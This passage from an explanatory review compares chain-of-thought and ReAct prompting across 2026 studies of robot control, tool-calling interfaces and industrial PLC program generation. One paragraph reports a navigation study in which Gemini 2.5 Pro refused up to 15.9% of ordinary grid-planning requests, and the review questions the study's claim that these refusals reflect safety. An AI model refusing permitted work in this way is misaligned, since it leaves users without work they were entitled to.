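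How much the delay matters depends on the deadline. Within one minute, Astra alone had completed 1% of the episodes, Opus alone none, and the policy with advice 53%. After two minutes, the figures were 37%, 22% and 77%. After five, Astra alone had reached 81% and the policy with advice 86%. Someone who only needs the task done within five minutes might see little difference between the two, apart from the number of tokens used.

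The comparison does not isolate the effect of how often the language model reasoned, because the systems also differed in training. The policy had learned from demonstrations of these tasks, and a further 840 training episodes had taught it to follow the advice, while the language models working alone had no such training. The results show that a fast policy and a slow adviser can work well together, but not that Astra or Opus would have done better alone by thinking less often.

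The policy could not use the advice without the extra training. When Zhang and colleagues added the same advice to the untrained policy's prompt, its success rate under a random error fell from 42% to 16%. When a user changed the task partway through, knowing the new goal did not help much unless the robot was in a position from which the policy could reach it. The policy completed the new task in 7% of episodes if it continued from where it was, but in 91% if the robot first retraced its movements.

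Frequent checks can also lower the success rate when nothing is wrong. When no errors were added, the policy alone succeeded in 96% of episodes and the policy with advice in 89%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to false alarms, although the difference is only about three episodes out of 45.

They avoided this loss in another test by bringing in the language model only after a failed first try. These are the success rates after at most two tries:

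| Second try | Constant error | Random error | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 7% | 40% | 97% |
| Policy with advice | 84% | 84% | 97% |

Unlike in the physics puzzles, both methods got a second try in this test, so the extra attempt cannot explain the gain. The gain must come from the advice, which combines new evidence about the robot's motion with the language model's reasoning about it. Zhang and colleagues did not test advice without written reasoning.

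### Deciding when to reason

The cost of a failure also affects whether a slower but more reliable prompt is worthwhile. Suppose a robot repeats a task until it succeeds, and each try has the same chance of success. Let p be the success rate, T the waiting time per try and F the time needed to put things right after a failure. The robot will need 1/p tries on average, of which (1 − p)/p will fail, so the expected time per success is

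T/p + F(1 − p)/p.

For GPT-4 Turbo on Equals, this comes to about 31 + 0.43F seconds for act-only prompting and 70 + 0.05F seconds for ReAct, which are equal when F is about 104 seconds. If somebody can reset the room in less time than that, repeating the act-only prompt is faster on average. If a failure breaks something, such as a cup, ReAct is the better choice.

This break-even point is only as reliable as the two success rates, which come from 20 runs each. If the prompts were equally likely to succeed, ReAct would never make up for its extra delay. However, Bode and colleagues required reasoning between all actions. A version of ReAct that reasoned only when necessary would take less time and might keep most of the benefit.

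Together, these studies suggest that reasoning between steps helps when an action returns information that affects what the robot should do next, but the right response is not obvious from that information alone. The model also needs the knowledge to interpret the information, a way to carry out its conclusion, and enough time to do so. Live Pong does not allow enough time for ReAct.

In the cup task, these conditions hold only at some steps. After a successful grasp, the robot should take the cup to the sink, and a thought would mostly add delay. When the second grasp fails because a plate is on top of the cup, the model has to decide where to put the plate and remember to return for the cup. A practical controller could handle the routine steps in a loop and call the model only when a grasp fails, provided the call includes what the robot found.

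## Do the gains carry over to newer models and other kinds of task?

A prompt that helped one model may do little for its successor, either because the newer model can do the task without help or because it already takes the prompted steps on its own. GPT-5 gained far less from supplied plans than GPT-3.5 did. The kind of task matters too, since turning a camera by the right angle takes different skills from putting errands in the right order.

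### What a direct prompt includes in 2026

When Wei and colleagues prompted PaLM directly in 2022, it answered without reasoning first. Given the same prompt, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. For example, in *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write industrial control programs with one request and no tools, which they call direct generation. All the models except GPT-4o had their built-in reasoning switched on. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a reasoning model's prompt therefore tests only whether a request for reasoning helps a model that already reasons.

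Tool calling also changes the baseline, because a model that receives each result before making its next call is already running the act-only loop. If it reasons between calls as well, it is effectively doing stepwise ReAct, and a ReAct prompt mostly changes the format of the reasoning.

*Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared CoT with a prompt that did not let the model output any reasoning. That prompt provides a no-reasoning baseline for GPT-4o-mini, but not necessarily for GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that can still reason before its visible answer begins.

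### Built-in reasoning and the user's share of the planning

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026) compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, using instructions from 226 master's students at Delft University of Technology. The students had to get a robot to visit checkpoints on a 13-by-7 grid without hitting obstacles. Software added the map and the robot's position to each instruction, and the model wrote the whole list of moves at once, with no observations along the way.

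Some students gave at least three coordinates for the robot to pass through (a low-level plan). Others stated only the goal and left the route to the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite does not reason before answering, while Gemini 2.5 Pro does. These are the success rates, with the approximate figures calculated from the relative rates that Dicke reports:

| Task | Model | All instructions | Low-level plans | Goals only |
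|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints, any order | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| Three checkpoints, any order | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5% | 46.9% | 52.0% |
| Three in order, no cell twice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | about 39% | about 34% |
| Four in order, no cell twice | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0% | about 35% | about 15% |

On the easiest task, a human plan nearly tripled Flash-Lite's success rate but did not help 2.5 Pro. On the hardest task, 2.5 Pro did more than twice as well with a human plan. Newer models may therefore still benefit from a human plan on harder tasks, even if they no longer need one on easy tasks.

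The two models also differ in size and generation, so the 29-point gap on the first task does not measure reasoning alone. Dicke also did not assign the students to a style of instruction, so the ones who worked out a full route may have been better at the task. Instructors had also recommended giving spatial hints before the harder tasks.

On the first task, collisions fell from 61.0% of plans with Flash-Lite to 31.7% with 2.5 Pro, the reasoning model, while refusal rates were similar at 4.1% and 5.1%. On the hardest task, 2.5 Pro refused 15.9% of the time, but in about 62% of runs it still produced a plan that broke a rule or missed a requirement. These figures support a narrower claim than Dicke's conclusion that the reasoning model preferred refusing a request to writing an unsafe plan.

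Longer reasoning did not reliably help. On the hardest task, runs succeeded 94.6% of the time when the reasoning contained no backtracking phrases, such as "I made a mistake", and 7.1% of the time when it contained three. As Dicke notes, this doesn't show that backtracking causes failure, because a hard instruction could produce both the backtracking and the bad plan.

Changing the reasoning budget of a single model gives a cleaner test. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, did this with several models and simulated robots. In one set of eleven tasks, the models steered a four-legged robot through mazes, searches and similar problems while a separate trained program moved its legs. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 whether it used no reasoning, a budget of 20,000 tokens or the highest setting. Claude Mythos Preview, a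 newer model, rose from 40.2 at its low setting to 54.1 at its highest.

More reasoning therefore made almost no difference to one model but a large difference to its successor, so the value of reasoning doesn't simply decline as models improve. The effect also depended on the task. The newer models did worse with a larger reasoning budget when they wrote Python controllers for two simple systems, a balancing pendulum and a hopping robot. Berman and colleagues suggest that the models overcomplicated easy problems, but many of the differences in these tests were within the margin of error.

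The tests of simple systems and low-level leg control also didn't account for the time reasoning takes, because the simulator paused while the model was working. Without reasoning, most turns took 2 to 15 seconds, depending partly on whether they included images. With high reasoning, a typical turn with Opus 4.6 or 4.7 took 15 to 60 seconds.

### What improved between model generations

Across nearly all the robots and tasks, the overall score of Anthropic's models rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. On the simple control tasks, the average first attempt was about equally good across Claude generations, with Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead, but later models improved much more as they saw the results of failed attempts and tried again. Mythos Preview was a partial exception, with better first attempts at balancing the pendulum.

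A test that allows only one program could miss this kind of progress entirely. The progress suggests that a write-run-revise loop may become more useful as models improve, even if asking for reasoning before the first program does not. However, these tests did not compare revisions with and without written thoughts, so they don't show whether the thoughts helped.

In one task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every movement command before the robot set off. A few practice runs improved every model's results, but on a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a particular sequence of moves rather than how to plan routes in general.

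How a model controlled the robot mattered about as much as which model was used. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers that balanced the four-legged robot about as well as those written by the best Claude models, but did much worse when they set the motor forces themselves at each step. Models may therefore rank differently when they write programs.

Extra information could also help more than switching to a newer model. When models moved a robot arm directly, the best success rate on 40 household tasks was 5.5%. On ten of those tasks, Mythos Preview went from 6% to 32% when it could move a marker over the camera image to get the identity and distance of the object there. Giving the models the four-legged robot's heading in degrees helped in every configuration tested. Both aids supplied information that the models had trouble extracting from the images.

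Fu and colleagues found that models did better when a separate model turned camera images into text. In the Anthropic tests, older Claude models also did better with text descriptions than with images, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. Newer models seem to get details from an image that a description leaves out. Keeping the text descriptions because they helped an older model would therefore make a newer one perform slightly worse.

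### How much of ReAct's lead comes from the interface

In function calling, the model writes a request in a set format, which software on the server must recognise before any tool can run. If the model uses a different format, the server reports that the model made no call. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* tests how such failures affect comparisons with ReAct. Two models solved 100 programming problems with the `run_tests` tool available.

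The documented settings for the Qwen2.5 family did not work for the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The server recognised none of its calls, although at least some of its replies contained text in the shape of a call. Llama-3.1-8B had a different problem. In 23 cases it tried to call the function that the problem had asked it to write, as if that were a tool. The researchers repaired both set-ups, Qwen's by changing how the server presented and read tool calls, and Llama's by using the official prompt template and forcing every call to match the permitted format. These are the problems solved out of 100:

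| Model | Method | First program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Function calling, original | 34 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Function calling, repaired | 46 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ReAct | 61 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Function calling, original | 53 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Function calling, repaired | 53 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | ReAct | 57 | 74 |

The repairs cut ReAct's lead from 31 points to 19 on Llama and from 21 to 12 on Qwen, so more than a third of the original lead on each model came from faulty function calling. The remaining leads are only suggestive, since neither is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

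ReAct's remaining lead also arose at different stages on the two models. On Llama, ReAct was already 15 points ahead after the first program, before any test results had come back, so observations can't explain most of the 19 points. On Qwen, it was only 4 points ahead then and gained the other 8 during revision. Llama's first programs might have been better because of the thoughts or because of the format. ReAct let the model write code in an ordinary code block, while function calling required it to put the whole program inside a structured request.

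In a further test, adding thoughts didn't reproduce ReAct's advantage. When the researchers asked Llama to write out its reasoning before each function call, its calls to the wrong tool rose from 23 to 59. They had asked it to think about the problem and its algorithm, which may have drawn its attention to the function it was supposed to write. Forcing the correct format, without asking for reasoning, reduced calls to the wrong tool from 22 to 0.

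A working tool did not guarantee a better result either. In a training experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the software that read the model's tool calls raised the number of tool runs during training from 10 to 16,844. Afterwards, the model trained with the working tool solved 427 of 542 test problems and the other solved 430, a difference that chance could easily explain.

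### From programming problems to household tasks

Zheng and colleagues ran CoT and no-reasoning prompts with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini on both MBPP, a programming benchmark, and ALFWorld, an interactive one. That comparison could test transfer directly, but they were testing a method for predicting success rates and did not publish the scores for each prompt. Their results therefore don't show whether a model that gains from CoT on MBPP also gains on ALFWorld.

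They do offer evidence on the related question of how many successful trials it takes to trust a program on new cases. They distinguish symbolic programs, which run without a language model, from prompt programs, which need the model on every run. A controller is a symbolic program, while a stepwise ReAct agent is a prompt program. For each of 70 tasks, the researchers had a language model write ten programs of each kind, then ran every program on about 100 inputs.

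Most of the symbolic programs were either right every time or wrong every time. Many prompt programs were right most of the time. This changes what a few successes are worth. If θ is a program's true success rate, then after a successes and b failures

P(θ | a, b) ∝ P(θ) · θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ,

where P(θ) is how common that success rate is among programs of the same kind. Suppose every controller either always works or never does. Three successes then prove that a controller always works. Now suppose that stepwise agents have success rates of 60%, 80% or 100%, each equally common. After three successes, the chance that an agent is perfect is 1/(0.6³ + 0.8³ + 1), or about 58%.

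Real controllers are unlikely to be this simple. The symbolic programs in the study handled tasks such as matching text patterns and transforming lists, where the same input always gives the same output. A robot's grasp can fail on one run and work on the next with identical code. The prompt programs were also closer to all-or-nothing on GPT-5-mini than on GPT-4o-mini.

The formula applies only if the new cases are of the same kind as the trials, and it can be hard to tell whether they are. Zheng and colleagues found that chemistry and engineering exam questions were worded very similarly but had quite different patterns of success. In ALFWorld, too, task types share most of their commands, yet ReAct's performance collapsed when its exemplars came from the wrong type.

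### Planning a task and controlling a movement

Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, separated several skills that a household robot needs and tested how thinking affected each one. The models worked from camera images in a simulated home. Four of the tests were:

- Perception: list the visible objects, where they are and what they are on or in.
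- Planning: carry out a task with several stages, using ready-made functions to move around.
- Alignment: turn the camera until a visible object is at the centre of the image.
- Navigation: move to within one metre of an object that is visible from the start.

The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus with and without thinking before each action. Thinking improved overall performance on perception and planning but lowered success rates on alignment and navigation.

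The planning test most resembles control code with high-level primitives. The model has to decide where to go and what to do there, while a function handles the movement. In the alignment and navigation tests, the model has to supply the angle or distance itself. Reasoning in words can help a model remember to open the fridge before putting something inside, but it may not help much to judge from an image whether to turn 15 degrees or 20.

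Peng and colleagues suggest that too much reasoning interferes with simple actions. They did not test that explanation against others, such as the model misjudging the angle and then reasoning from it to a wrong command. They also tested only two models, both now old. In the Anthropic tests, Mythos Preview steered a robot better when it reasoned more, so reasoning does not always hurt navigation. Those tasks required more searching and remembering than walking towards a visible object does.

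If a ready-made function can centre the camera or approach an object, the model can focus its reasoning on choosing the object. A gain from chain-of-thought prompting measured with such functions may disappear when the model has to choose the angles and distances itself.

### Industrial programs that pass their checks and fail in the plant

Kim and colleagues used PLCWorld to test complete control programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that read sensors and operate conveyors, motors and grippers. PLCWorld has 100 tasks, each with several variations in starting conditions, equipment speeds or outside signals, for 473 cases in all. A simulated plant responds to each command, and its new state determines the program's next sensor readings.

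The study shows that a program can look correct and still be far from working, but it does not test CoT or ReAct by themselves. It does not compare the same model with its reasoning on and off, and it never has a model reason, act on the plant and see what happened.

One kind of mistake involves a gripper that must hold a part before lifting it. In simplified form, a faulty program and a better one might look like this:

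```
Faulty:  close gripper; wait 0.15 s; raise lift
Better:  close gripper; wait until "holding" is on; raise lift
```

If the gripper takes 0.2 seconds to close, the faulty program raises the lift without the part. The commands are valid and in the right order, so checking the code alone won't reveal the problem. A model could avoid it by reasoning, since the prompts included the possible response times and a warning that sending a command does not prove the action has finished.

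Over three runs, 1,393 of GPT-5.5's 1,419 programs passed a basic check of their structure and their use of inputs and outputs, but 37% of those that passed then failed their task, broke a safety rule or did both. The success rate was about 84% on easy and medium tasks but 25% on hard ones, in which separate jobs had to share equipment. Doubling the time allowed raised the overall success rate by only 1.3 points, so slowness alone did not explain most of the failures.

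The researchers also adapted four systems that have a model write a PLC program, check it and revise it. All four used GPT-5.5, as did the direct prompt they were compared with:

| Method | Success rate | Difference from direct, with 95% confidence interval | Median tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 61.1% | | 11,500 |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | −3.2 points (−11.3 to 5.2) | 48,300 |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | −8.2 points (−17.7 to 1.3) | 73,100 |
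| AutoPLC | 63.0% | +1.9 points (−6.3 to 10.4) | 31,000 |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | −5.7 points (−13.9 to 2.2) | 523,900 |

None of the systems clearly beat the direct prompt, although they used roughly 3 to 45 times as many tokens in a separate test on 18 tasks. Agents4PLC and SemaPLC did worse than the average of three direct runs by more than the margin of error. The systems tested were adapted versions with limits on time and model calls, so the results may not apply to the original systems.

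Much of this is probably because the systems learned only whether a program compiled or met certain formal rules, not how it performed in the simulated plant. ReAct had a similar problem when its only tool was a Python syntax checker. The checks also led to few revisions by two of the systems in the 18-task test. LLM4PLC revised its first program on five tasks and AutoPLC on two.

A check can also repeat the model's mistake. In one task, a gripper had to hand a part to a receiver. Agents4PLC had GPT-5.5 write both the program and the rules for checking it, and both required the receiver to confirm that it had the part before the gripper could let go. In the plant, the receiver could confirm only after the gripper let go, so the program passed its checks but then waited forever for the confirmation.

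Across all its tasks, Agents4PLC's checks did little to separate good programs from bad ones. Programs that passed the checks succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, and programs found to violate the system's rules succeeded in 49 of 53, about 92% in both groups. The two groups covered different tasks, so this comparison doesn't precisely measure the checks' accuracy. For most of the other tasks, the checks ran out of time before producing a result.

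Giving GPT-5.5 a record of what its program did in the simulated plant would be a much better test of a write-run-revise loop. After one run, the record would show the lift rising while the "holding" sensor was still off. Kim and colleagues did not compare the simulation's responses with measurements from physical equipment, so it might still differ from a real plant.
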